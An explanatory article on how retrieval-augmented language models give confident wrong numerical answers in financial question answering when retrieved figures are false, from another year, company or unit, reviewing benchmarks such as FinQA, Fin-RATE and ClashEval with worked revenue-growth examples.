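# How wrong or mismatched retrieved figures lead language models to confident wrong numerical answers

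## How a retrieval system answers a question with a number

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. A search step first finds relevant passages in a collection of documents. The system then adds these passages, called the retrieved context, to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge doesn't cover private files or anything that happened after its training ended.

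Retrieval systems are commonly used to answer questions about company reports. Analysts often want figures that the reports don't print, such as a growth rate or a margin, so the model has to calculate them from numbers in the retrieved text. If one of those numbers is wrong, or belongs to another year or company, the model can still complete the calculation and return a precise percentage without signaling any uncertainty.

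An invented company had revenue of $3.60bn in 2022, $4.00bn in 2023 and $4.20bn in 2024. An analyst asks how much its revenue grew in 2024. The correct answer is 5.0%.

### From the filing to the prompt

The system has to find its figures in long documents. The 84 filings by US public companies described in *AgenticRAG* (2026) average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), and total 9.8 million tokens. A current model can process one such filing whole, but hardly an archive of them. So the system splits every document into passages, called chunks, before it receives any questions.

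Where a document is split into passages affects what the model can answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline modelled on those used in industry and collected its errors. In one case, the split came just after a sentence about a travel firm introducing an online booking platform in April 2019. The passage that reached the model praised the platform without describing it, and the model replied that the documents did not specify which platform it was. Numbers in tables are even more likely to be separated from their context because their labels are elsewhere in the table. The year heads the column, the measure heads the row, and "in millions" may appear only once, at the top. In *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) addressed part of this problem by turning each table row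 into sentences such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", which keeps the year with the number.

When the question arrives, the system ranks the passages by how well they match it. The usual tool is an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, compared ten ways of retrieving pages from financial reports, and their embeddings had 3,072 numbers each. The score for a question q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

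cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine similarity between two embeddings equals 1 when they point the same way. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. It gives rare words more weight, gives each further repetition of a word less, and corrects for the length of the passage. BM25 is good at matching exact strings, such as a company's name or a fiscal year, which embeddings can fail to distinguish from similar ones.

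Many systems run both methods and merge the two rankings. Akarsu and colleagues scored each passage 1/(60 + rank) on each list and added the two scores. A passage ranked second on both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, which puts it above one ranked first on one list and fourth on the other (1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320). Often a second model, called a reranker, then scores each passage by processing it together with the question. This is too slow for a whole collection, so Akarsu and colleagues reranked only the 50 best candidates and kept ten. All of these scores measure resemblance to the question, so a paragraph on revenue growth in 2023 can score high for a question about revenue growth in 2024.

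Only the top few passages enter the prompt, so the model answers without the rest of the archive. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025), in *T²-RAGBench*, passed three to the model, and Akarsu and colleagues passed five. Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara (2026), in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, started with ten and went up to thirty when a first answer scored badly.

### From the prompt to the answer

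The prompt now contains the question and a few passages with many numbers in them. The model has to pick the operands, the numbers that enter the calculation, which here are 4.20 for 2024 and 4.00 for 2023. It also has to pick an operation, carry it out, and state the result with the right sign and unit.

A large language model usually does all of this in one stretch of text, sometimes handing the arithmetic to a calculator or a piece of code, and the separate decisions are hard to see. Older systems kept them apart. Chen and colleagues had their models write a short program for *FinQA*, which a computer then ran. In their notation the growth question becomes:

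subtract(4.20, 4.00), divide(#0, 4.00)

The symbol #0 stands for the result of the first step, 0.20, and the second step turns it into 0.05, or 5.0%. The notation has ten operations. Division is the most common because much of financial analysis consists of ratios. About 92% of the questions in *FinQA* need no more than two steps.

Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *TAT-QA*, divided the work into even smaller steps. Their model, TagOp, first marks the table cells and words it will use as evidence. One classifier then chooses among ten operators, another puts two numbers in order when order matters, as in subtraction, and another chooses the scale (thousands, millions, billions, a percentage or none). When Zhu and colleagues examined 100 of TagOp's errors, 84 came from wrong or missing evidence and only nine from a wrong calculation on the right evidence. Current models calculate far better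 than TagOp, which is a small model, so choosing the wrong operands probably causes an even larger share of their errors.

Nothing later in the sequence tests that choice. Division works as well on 3.60 as it does on 4.00.

### False figures and misaligned figures

A false figure is a number in the retrieved context that is wrong for the thing it describes. For example, the passage might wrongly give the company's 2024 revenue as $4.62bn. The cause might be a misprint, deliberate tampering, or an error by the software that converts a PDF into text. Zhu and colleagues warn that the tables they extracted automatically could contain misread numbers, which their annotators had to correct or delete by hand.

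A misaligned figure is correct for some period, entity, measure or unit, but not for the one in the question. The $3.60bn is the company's actual revenue for 2022, and it leads to an error only when the model uses it as the base for calculating growth in 2024.

| Operands | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 2024 and 2023 figures | (4.20 − 4.00) / 4.00 | 5.0% |
| Misaligned base, from 2022 | (4.20 − 3.60) / 3.60 | 16.7% |
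| False 2024 figure | (4.62 − 4.00) / 4.00 | 15.5% |

Both wrong answers are about three times the true rate, believable for a growing company, and free of arithmetic errors. The company did grow 16.7% over the two years from 2022 to 2024, though the analyst did not ask about that period, but 15.5% is not its growth over any period. The system can catch the misaligned base from the "2022" heading over its column, if the heading was kept when the document was split. Nothing in the passage shows that $4.62bn is wrong, so catching that error requires a second source or a model that happens to have learned the real number.

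A retrieved figure can match the year in a question and still be for the wrong company, measure or unit. Xiong and colleagues treat company identity as a separate problem from reporting periods, because a ticker symbol, a subsidiary and a former name may refer to the same business or to different ones. They also keep a small lexicon that maps informal terms to the measures in the filings ("top line" to revenue) and converts between thousands, millions and billions. A system can take the wrong number even from the right page. One question in *TAT-QA* about the change in a balance between two year-ends called for 375 − 2,032, but TagOp computed 1,941 − 2,032, using a different number from the same material.

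Some wrong numbers are not caused by the retrieved figures. The model may have the right operands but calculate incorrectly. TagOp, for example, subtracted 39% from 20% instead of 20% from 39%; the same reversal in the revenue example would give a fall of 4.8%. The model may also invent a figure that has no source in its prompt. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that 5.4% of a general model's summaries of financial text contained currency amounts that the input did not support. The rate was 82.5% after further training on financial language and 90.8% after training that also covered financial knowledge and calculation.

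Published error counts do not always separate errors this way. Leung and colleagues have separate categories for fabricated content and for factual answers that do not answer the query, but their category of numerical errors includes both arithmetic mistakes and misquoted quantities. They also leave out faults in the documents themselves, so their scheme has no category for a false figure in a source.

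### Four benchmarks

Four sets of test questions recur in research on financial question answering.

*FinQA* gives the model one page of a large US company's earnings report, including text and a table, and a question written by a finance professional. The model must return a program that computes the answer. Chen and colleagues grade the program on whether its result is correct (execution accuracy) and whether it is mathematically equivalent to the expert's program (program accuracy).

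*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same report pages but arranges the questions into conversations, so the model may have to work out from an earlier turn what "that sum" refers to. The model again returns a program, now for the latest question, and the same two measures apply.

*TAT-QA* gives a model a table from a financial report and at least two surrounding paragraphs. The model must answer with words from that material or a number with its scale. Zhu and colleagues grade the answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words but none for a number with the wrong scale.

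*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about the filings of 40 companies. Depending on the setup, the model receives no document, passages from a search, a whole filing, or only the page with the evidence. The model replies in free text, and human reviewers mark the reply as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer.

*FinQA*, *ConvFinQA* and *TAT-QA* all supply the right document in advance, so they do not test whether a system can find it. *FinQA*'s "retriever" only selects sentences and table rows within the page that the model already has. A model working on these datasets can still take a figure from the wrong year or row, but it cannot easily take one from the wrong company.

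Removing the page and having a search system look for it doesn't work either, because the question may not identify the page. One question in *FinQA*, for example, asks for the net change in tax positions in 2014 without naming the company. Strich and colleagues had financial experts check a sample from *FinQA*, *ConvFinQA* and TAT-DQA (a different set from *TAT-QA*, also drawn from financial reports), and only 11.8% of the original questions had a single correct answer without their document. For *T²-RAGBench*, they used a language model to rewrite 23,088 of the questions with details such as the company's name and the year of the report. A system then has to find the right page among 7,318 documents. Their grading rule, Number Match, accepts an answer within 1% of the correct one but ignores its sign and any factor of ten. It would reject both 16.7% and 15.5% in the revenue example, but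 it would accept $4.20 million in place of $4.20 billion, so it misses most unit errors.

*FinanceBench* tests retrieval in only some of its setups. In one, a single search index covers all the filings, so the system must find the right company, year and page. In another, each filing has its own index, so the system only has to find the right page. The setups that supply a whole filing or the evidence page involve no search, so a *FinanceBench* score means little unless the reader knows which setup produced it. The sample is also small. According to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), only 150 of the questions are public, and Islam and colleagues also graded their own models on 150. With that many questions, each one changes the score by two thirds of a percentage point.

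## How retrieval delivers the wrong figure, and how often answers suffer

A benchmark that supplies the right page doesn't test retrieval, the step at which figures from other years and companies enter the prompt. Three research groups have measured scores both with the right material supplied and with material found by a search. Their better models lost about 40% to 75% of their scores when the material came from a search, partly because the wrong passage often looks almost exactly like the right one.

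### Why search confuses similar passages

Companies usually write an annual report by updating the figures and dates in the previous one and keeping the headings, the accounting policies and most of the sentences. If two passages each contain 200 distinct words and share 195 of them, an embedding that gave every word equal weight would give the passages a cosine similarity of 195/200, or 0.975. Real embeddings are more elaborate than word counts, but a few different words, such as the year, still tend to have little effect on the similarity.

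Matching exact words helps less than one might expect, because a year appears in many passages that are not about it. The 2024 report prints 2023 figures for comparison, and the 2023 report may mention 2024 in a schedule of debt repayments. In its common form, BM25 gives a word that occurs in n of N passages the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In an archive of 1,000 passages, a word found in ten of them gets a weight of 4.56. If "2024" occurs in 600, its weight is 0.51, about a ninth as much. A passage about the wrong year can easily make up for not containing "2024" by matching one unusual word in the question.

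Keyword search handles years better than embeddings do. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,472 US filings from 43 companies. For questions that follow one company over several years, BM25, a keyword method, found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, against 74.7% for an embedding model adapted to finance. The embedding model did better on questions that compare companies, retrieving evidence on several companies in 23.8% of cases against 10.4% for BM25, probably because companies describe similar things in different words.

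Merging the two rankings doesn't reliably combine their strengths. Strich and colleagues got their best results from a merged search, but Jiang and colleagues' merged search found less of the right evidence than either method alone on two of three question types, and an amount between the two on the third. The two methods' lists shared almost no passages, so adding the scores mostly pushed down passages that only one method had found.

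A retrieved figure may be for the right company and year and still be the wrong one to use. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) describes a question about how much a company's provision for income taxes changed from 2018 to 2019. The first search returned the 2019 provision, $142 million, from the income statement. For 2018 it returned an "income tax expense" of $128 million from the notes, which used a different accounting treatment. The model computed a rise of 10.94%. The income statement gave $135 million for 2018, so the correct answer was 5.19%.

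Labels vary even more between companies. *LEDGER* (2026), a benchmark built from the annual reports of 738 companies, reports that even a measure as basic as revenue appears under company-specific labels, scales and scopes. "Revenue" may cover the whole group at one company and a single line of business at another, and a search engine can use only the wording to tell them apart.

### Lost headers, labels and units

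Some figures lose their labels before the search begins. Suppose the example company's report has a table row reading "Revenue 3,600 4,000 4,200", with the years in the header and "in millions" above it. Software that flattens the table into plain text and cuts it below the header produces a passage with three numbers but no years or units. Many companies print the latest year first, and a model that assumed that order here would take 3,600 as the 2024 figure and report that revenue fell by 10%.

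*Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured this loss in a 780-page financial report. With ordinary splitting, 18.0% of the passages had lost their unit. A splitter that recognizes tables and copies the headers into each piece cut that to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the passages containing numbers still had no fiscal-year header.

Keeping a long table in one piece creates a different problem, because an embedding model reads only up to a fixed number of tokens and ignores the rest. The vector for a large table therefore represents only its opening rows, and a figure near the bottom doesn't affect whether the search finds the table. *Evidence-Unit Fairness and the Limits of Query-Adaptive Sparse-Dense Fusion* (2026) found that a large share of the marked evidence in *FinDER*, a set of financial questions, begins past the point where a compact embedding model stops reading. BM25 doesn't have this limit because it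 indexes the full text.

Many systems also label each passage with metadata, such as the company's ticker, the type of filing and the section, and search only the passages whose labels fit the question. A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because the filter removes the right passage before ranking. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports a related fault in a system for questions about US filings. Every section heading in an annual report appears in the table of contents and again in the body. The system's first program used the wrong occurrence for NVIDIA's risk factors and stored 40 characters instead of 114,916. The system uses passages only for text and takes its numbers from structured data.

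*Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on US filings and sorted 944 confident wrong answers by type of error. In 57%, the model gave the right digits at the wrong scale or unit, for example by reading thousands as millions. Another 30% used a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% used the wrong item. The count doesn't separate cases where the header was lost from cases where the model ignored it, so it can't show how many of these errors better document processing would prevent.

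The same ten models were right 79.2% of the time on current-period figures from the main financial statements, 46.0% on figures for business segments, and 41.4% on numbers in running text. A segment table repeats the same measures for each division, so it contains many more plausible wrong figures.

### Training a retriever on near misses

Developers can train an embedding model to separate passages that it would otherwise confuse. Shu and colleagues did this with 6,251 training questions from *FinQA*. For each question, they identified the measure, the company or unit, and the period in the correct passage. They then searched for passages that matched two of these but not the third. They found 26,879 such near misses, or "hard negatives", about four per question.

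Training used a contrastive loss, a score that falls as the question's vector moves toward the right passage and away from the near misses:

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the question and the right passage, each s⁻ is its similarity to a near miss, and τ is a constant, set to 0.05, that magnifies small differences. If the right passage scores 0.82 and a single near miss scores 0.80, the loss is 0.51. If training moves them to 0.90 and 0.70, the loss drops to 0.02. To separate the scores this way, the model must give more weight to whatever distinguishes the two passages, such as the year.

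The near misses fell into four types. Shu and colleagues also retrained the model without each type in turn, which gives some idea of how much each contributes. Recall@5 is the share of correct passages that appear among the first five results.

| Type of near miss | Example | Share of mined examples | Recall@5 without this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another period | 2019 instead of 2020 | 38.2% | 79.2% |
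| Another measure | cost of revenue instead of revenue | 29.5% | 77.6% |
| Another entity | subsidiary instead of parent | 21.1% | 80.9% |
| Another level of detail | one segment instead of the whole company | 11.2% | 80.1% |

These percentages are shares of mined training examples. They depend on what *FinQA*'s reports contain and how the mining rules work, so they don't mean that 38.2% of retrieval errors in use involve the wrong period. The last column shows that leaving out near misses with another measure hurt recall most, even though wrong-period near misses were more common. None of the four types counted covers units, so this training does not specifically teach a retriever to tell thousands from millions.

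In a collection of 52,847 passages, recall@5 was 82.3% with all four types, compared with 72.6% for a general embedding model. It is unclear what the higher number measures, because elsewhere the paper gives 82.3% as the recall after three rounds of searching and only 69.7% after the first. In any case, the effect on answers was smaller. Replacing the trained retriever with the general one lowered the full system's accuracy on *FinQA* from 76.8% to 73.8%.

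### What answers lose when the system has to search

*T²-RAGBench* should be a fairly easy test of search, because its rewritten questions name the company and the year. Strich and colleagues gave two open models the correct page, the top three pages from a search, or no page. With no page, the models answered about 5% of questions correctly, so they knew very few of these figures from training.

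*FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects 5,703 questions that investment professionals had typed into a financial question service. Experts marked the evidence in company filings. The questions are terse, which makes the search harder. "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue" asks for Morgan Stanley's compound annual growth rate, but the system has to work out the company, the measure and the period. For a tenth of the questions, models received either the section with the evidence or the top ten passages from a search, and a language model graded their answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the experts' answers.

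*Fin-RATE* has three kinds of questions: details from a single passage, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. Jiang and colleagues gave the models being tested either the right passages or the top five passages from a search. They counted an answer as correct only if a panel of three language models judged it fully correct and complete.

| Test | Model | Right material supplied | Best search result |
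|---|---|---|---|
| *T²-RAGBench* | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.7% | 40.9% |
| *T²-RAGBench* | QwQ-32B | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| *FinDER* | o1 | 68.1 | 33.0 |
| *FinDER* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5 | 33.9 |
| *Fin-RATE*, details | GPT-5 | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| *Fin-RATE*, comparisons | GPT-5 | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| *Fin-RATE*, changes over time | GPT-5 | 43.5% | 18.8% |

The two figures in each *Fin-RATE* pair are only roughly comparable. GPT-5 could also search the web when it had the right passages, and the retrieval results come from samples of 500 questions of each kind. The samples for comparisons and changes over time include only questions that need five passages or fewer.

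In *T²-RAGBench*, almost all of the lost accuracy comes from searches that missed the right page. The best search put the right page among the top three for 49.4% of questions. If Llama answered 72.7% of those correctly and 5.1% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 38.5%, slightly below the 40.9% it achieved. The extra pages in the prompt therefore seem to have done little harm when the right one was there. The difference may come from other pages that print the same figure, such as the following year's report.

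Attempts to improve the search had mixed effects. The best commercial embedding model that Strich and colleagues tried ranked the right page first for 34.6% of questions and in the top five for 57.4%, compared with 26.4% and 49.7% for the open model they used for their main results. Adding a reranker lowered Llama's accuracy to 30.5%, from 35.8% with a plain embedding search. Having the model summarize the retrieved pages before answering lowered it to 22.2%, because the summaries left out figures needed to answer the questions.

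A low score can reflect refusals and incomplete answers as well as confident wrong numbers. *T²-RAGBench* marks a refusal as incorrect, so its scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong figures. *Fin-RATE* allows a rough separation of factual errors from other failures. When GPT-5 had the right passages, 15% of its answers about details contained factual errors, as did 29% of its comparisons and 24% of its answers about changes over time. Many of its other failed answers were accurate but incomplete. Human experts answered 83% to 92% of the same questions fully and correctly, so most of the questions are answerable.

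*FinDER* gives a better sign that models answer from the wrong material. Choi and colleagues scored both correctness, judged against experts' answers, and faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved passages support an answer. On questions that require a calculation, the four models scored only 23 to 25 for correctness but 70 to 82 for faithfulness. Either misaligned figures or incomplete passages could produce this pattern, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between them.

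Only 15.5% of *FinDER*'s questions need a calculation, which would be about 90 of those Choi and colleagues tested. Their two results tables also differ by up to five points on individual models' overall scores with retrieved passages, though all four models score between 28 and 34 in both. Models score more than 30 points higher when given the right evidence, a gap much larger than the discrepancy between the tables.

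Scores fall similarly on a bank's own documents when questions draw on more sources. Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, tested four retrieval systems on FinDoc-RAG, a nine-level benchmark of more than 600 questions about 46 documents from the Swiss bank UBS. On a scale where 1 means every answer is correct, the systems averaged 0.81 on questions about a single quotation from one long report and 0.32 on questions that combine a whole group of related documents.

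The decline was uneven. At one level that combines several documents, one system answered every question correctly and the plain embedding search scored 0.83. The paper's abstract reports 0.91 for extracting facts and 0.44 for combining documents, but the best systems in its results table score 0.84 and 0.48 on those two levels. FinDoc-RAG also includes legal policies and marketing brochures, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues designed it to test general understanding of financial documents, so its scores are weak evidence of how systems handle numbers specifically.

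In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of *FinanceBench* questions correctly when it had no documents, a figure that Choi and colleagues still cited as a reason to use retrieval. Several generations of models have followed, so the 2023 results are no guide to how current models perform.

### Wrong years and wrong companies

Jiang and colleagues sorted failures into thirteen types, from invented figures to misread questions. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes another system for answering questions about filings, uses a similar scheme. It has separate codes for a wrong scale (millions for billions) and a wrong fiscal period, which is useful because the two errors need different corrections.

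The search failed most often on comparisons between companies. For 75.4% of these questions in *Fin-RATE*, it returned none of the right passages. In 57.6% of questions involving several companies, it missed at least one company, leaving the model to compare one company's figures with nothing or with whatever else was in the prompt. For questions about changes over time, the right passage ranked below third in 7.6% of cases, and in another 5.0% it made the top three but similar passages crowded it out. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this to near-identical paragraphs from other years.

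Models still make errors of this kind when given the right passages. With those passages, 5.0% of errors on questions about changes over time came from using a figure from the wrong period, and 8.4% came from inventing a trend. The largest group, 35.4%, came from misunderstanding the question, often by summarizing each year separately instead of describing how things had changed.

In one *Fin-RATE* example, a model answering a question about a company's revenue by region swapped the percentages for two years. The correct figures were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, so the swap turned a fall of five percentage points into a rise. A check that only looked for the two numbers in the source would have found both. In another case, a model comparing two companies' finances credited one with the other's improvement in cash and mixed 2021 data into an account of 2020.

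Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, report a similar mixture in a system that had retrieved relevant evidence. An analyst asked how export controls affected NVIDIA's business in China in fiscal 2025. The answer also included charges from fiscal 2026 and later restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 chip. Those charges were real and closely related to the subject, so only the passage's date showed that it didn't belong.

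### Results for current models

Most of the models in these tests are now old. Better models read financial documents more accurately but still mix up periods and entities. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 on statements that report cumulative totals for the year to date. To find one quarter's profit, a model has to subtract the previous total. In one case, a model did this correctly for the current year but used the cumulative profit for the first nine months of 2021 as its base instead of the profit for the third quarter alone. On tasks that required matching the reporting basis across full tables, Gemini 3.1 scored 64.0%, GPT-5.4 50.0% and Claude 4.5 27.9%.

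*NumTrace* (2026) ran three more recent models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) through the same system, which searched 2,163 documents. The benchmark has 540 questions, and its grading program checks three things about every numerical claim: whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, whether the number refers to what the claim describes, and whether an authoritative source supports both. Of the claims that failed, between 67.5% and 81.8% were what *NumTrace* calls RNWA errors, broadly a real number attached to the wrong thing.

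The models had the most trouble with groups of companies that file together. In a joint filing, a parent and its subsidiaries may each report the same measure for the same year under the same label. Even when a search finds the right filing, it contains several possible figures, and only the company's name distinguishes them.

Scanned documents can produce misread figures as well as misaligned ones. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested how well agents (models that use software tools over several steps) could find and report single figures from scanned US Treasury records. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Most failures were wrong numbers, and many of those were off by a single digit. Gemini often ran out of time but was usually right when it answered, while Claude answered faster and misread figures more often. Two systems with similar scores can therefore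 differ a good deal in how often they give a wrong number.

### A field test in Korea

Benchmark designers choose their questions, so benchmark error rates don't carry over directly to systems in use. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare field test of a retrieval-based chatbot at a Korean financial company. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as errors. This broad category included outdated source documents, poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and answers that were merely too long. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations.

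Applying that percentage to all 960 flagged answers gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265. The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones, and Cho and colleagues don't say how the experts selected them. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers were hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them were. The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 answers nobody flagged contained no hallucinations. Assessors can easily miss a plausible wrong figure, so the true rate could be higher than any of these figures.

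The experts classified 22 of the 224 confirmed cases, or 9.8%, as number errors. On the same assumptions, that is about 2% of all the chatbot's answers. Another 73 cases contained fabricated details, some of which may have been figures, so 22 is a minimum.

The number errors also differ somewhat from the errors that bad retrieval produces. Cho and colleagues judge hallucinations against the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, and a number error is one that contradicts them. If the chatbot accurately repeated an old interest rate from an outdated document, the answer might be among the 960 flagged errors, but it wouldn't count as a number error. Two other categories are closer to retrieval errors. In 65 cases the chatbot answered although the retrieved documents lacked the evidence, and in ten it ignored a condition in the question. The published counts don't show how many of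 those 75 answers contained a figure.

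## When a false figure contradicts what the model remembers

A model that learned in training the example company's true 2024 revenue, $4.20bn, may be able to reject a passage that gives it as $4.62bn. In the most detailed test with numbers, six models from 2024 replaced a correct prior answer, the one they gave without the document, with the document's wrong one in 31% to 63% of cases.

### Altering the documents

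That test comes from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). Wu and colleagues collected web pages on six subjects and had GPT-4o write a question about each page, along with the answer and the excerpt that contained it. The subjects are drug doses (249 questions), news (238), Olympic records (191), and years, people's names, and places (200 each). They report a total of 1,294 questions, but these counts add up to 1,278.

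ClashEval first asked a model each question without any document, to record what it would answer from memory. It then changed the answer in a relevant excerpt and asked again with that excerpt in the prompt. For doses, records and news, it multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10. It moved years by up to a century in either direction, and it replaced each name or place with three alternatives, ranging from a similar real name to an absurd one. The prompt used wording from popular retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) software, which tells the model to answer from the retrieved context.

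| Model | Kept its right answer | Followed the wrong document | Gave a third answer | Followed a right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

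The first three percentages in each row cover only cases where the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong. The last percentage covers cases where the prior answer was wrong and the document was right. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right documents equally often, but Opus accepted about half as many wrong ones, so a model can resist false figures without ignoring correct ones.

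Wu and colleagues also report a lower "context bias", 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, under what appears to be the same definition. Each of these values is half the matching rate in the table, to within rounding, probably because they divided by all the cases in which either the document or the prior answer was right, with equal numbers of each. The 60.8% is more useful because it measures how often GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer.

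These rates combine numbers with names and places. Most of the altered documents contain a changed number, because names and places got only three versions per question, but there is no separate published rate for numbers. Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. One gives 49.45 seconds as the men's Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. Because Wu and colleagues added the errors deliberately, their rates show what happens once a wrong document is in the prompt, but not how often one gets there.

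### The size of the error and the strength of the memory

Two patterns help predict when a model will follow the document. Both involve the context preference rate, which is the share of answers that follow the retrieved figure when it differs from the model's prior answer.

Models follow a false figure in a document less often as it moves further from the truth. A number multiplied by 1.2 misleads a model more often than one multiplied by 10. Models that did better overall started from a lower rate of following false figures, and their rate also fell more steeply. For the same size of change, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o.

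The rate also falls as the model's prior answer becomes more probable. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and Wu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these over the whole answer. As a probability, this average is

p = exp[(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose token probabilities they could obtain. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and subject. At −0.45, raising the prior answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the context preference rate by about 32 percentage points. At −0.1 the same rise lowers it by only seven.

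One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg.

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the reference | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted a dose of 45 mg, 50% above the maximum, but rejected one ten times too high. When it rejected the false figure, it returned to its prior answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong, so this question isn't among the cases behind the 60.8%. Closeness to the prior answer alone doesn't determine which figures the model accepts, since it rejected 12 mg, which is proportionally closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is.

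A model can also answer with a number between the one it remembers and the one in the document. Asked what year a congressman became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, and the correct year was 1976. When the document gave 1987, it answered 1977.

### Figures the model never learned

Both regularities depend on the model having some relevant memory, and the models had very little for recent news. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly, compared with 62.8% of the Olympic records questions. The other five models scored between 6.3% and 10.9% on news. GPT-4o's prior answers on news also had a lower average probability than those on drug doses (0.47 against 0.82).

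As with news, models seem to have no correct prior answer for most figures in company reports, since they scored only about 5% in *T²-RAGBench* without the page. The 60.8% therefore probably understates the danger. GPT-4o followed a correct document 90.3% of the time when its own answer was wrong, and that rate may be a better guide. A model that doesn't know a company's revenue should accept $4.62bn about as readily as $4.20bn.

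Most realistic errors are also small. The false $4.62bn is 10% above the true figure, while the smallest change in *ClashEval* is 20%. A model with a rough estimate of the company's size might reject revenue of $42bn, but it would have little basis for rejecting a figure that is only 10% too high.

The same tendency to accept an unfamiliar figure makes retrieval useful. With the correct document, GPT-4o's accuracy on the news questions rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

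### Prompts, extra documents and a correction

The wording of the prompt affects how much a model relies on the document. Wu and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict one, which told GPT-4 to use only the document, and a loose one, which also asked it to use reasonable judgment. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and how often it did so fell more steeply as the model's prior answer became more probable. Many developers of financial systems want something like the strict prompt to stop the model from answering from memory, but that prompt also makes the model less resistant to false figures.

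Adding documents reduced how often GPT-4o followed a wrong document more than it did for Claude Opus. Wu and colleagues added four documents with similar embeddings to each prompt. When its prior answer was right, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% with one document. For Claude Opus the rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But when the document was right, Opus also followed it less often, in 77.8% of cases instead of 90.1%, and the share of answers that matched neither the document nor its prior answer rose from 5.7% to 15.5%. In a financial archive, the extra documents would often be reports from other years, so they could introduce new wrong figures while weakening the influence of the false one.

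Wu and colleagues also tried using the model's own probabilities to choose between the two answers. In the simple version, the model answers once without the document and once with it, and the system returns the answer with the higher average token probability. This favors the answer given with the document, because almost any answer that a model can take from a document gets a very high probability.

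The calibrated rule compares percentiles instead of raw probabilities. Suppose the prior answer has a probability of 0.75, higher than 90% of all prior answers, while the document's answer has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of answers from documents. The simple rule picks the document's answer, and the calibrated rule picks the prior answer.

| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wrong document followed | Right document rejected for the prior answer |
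|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Simple comparison | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Calibrated comparison | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

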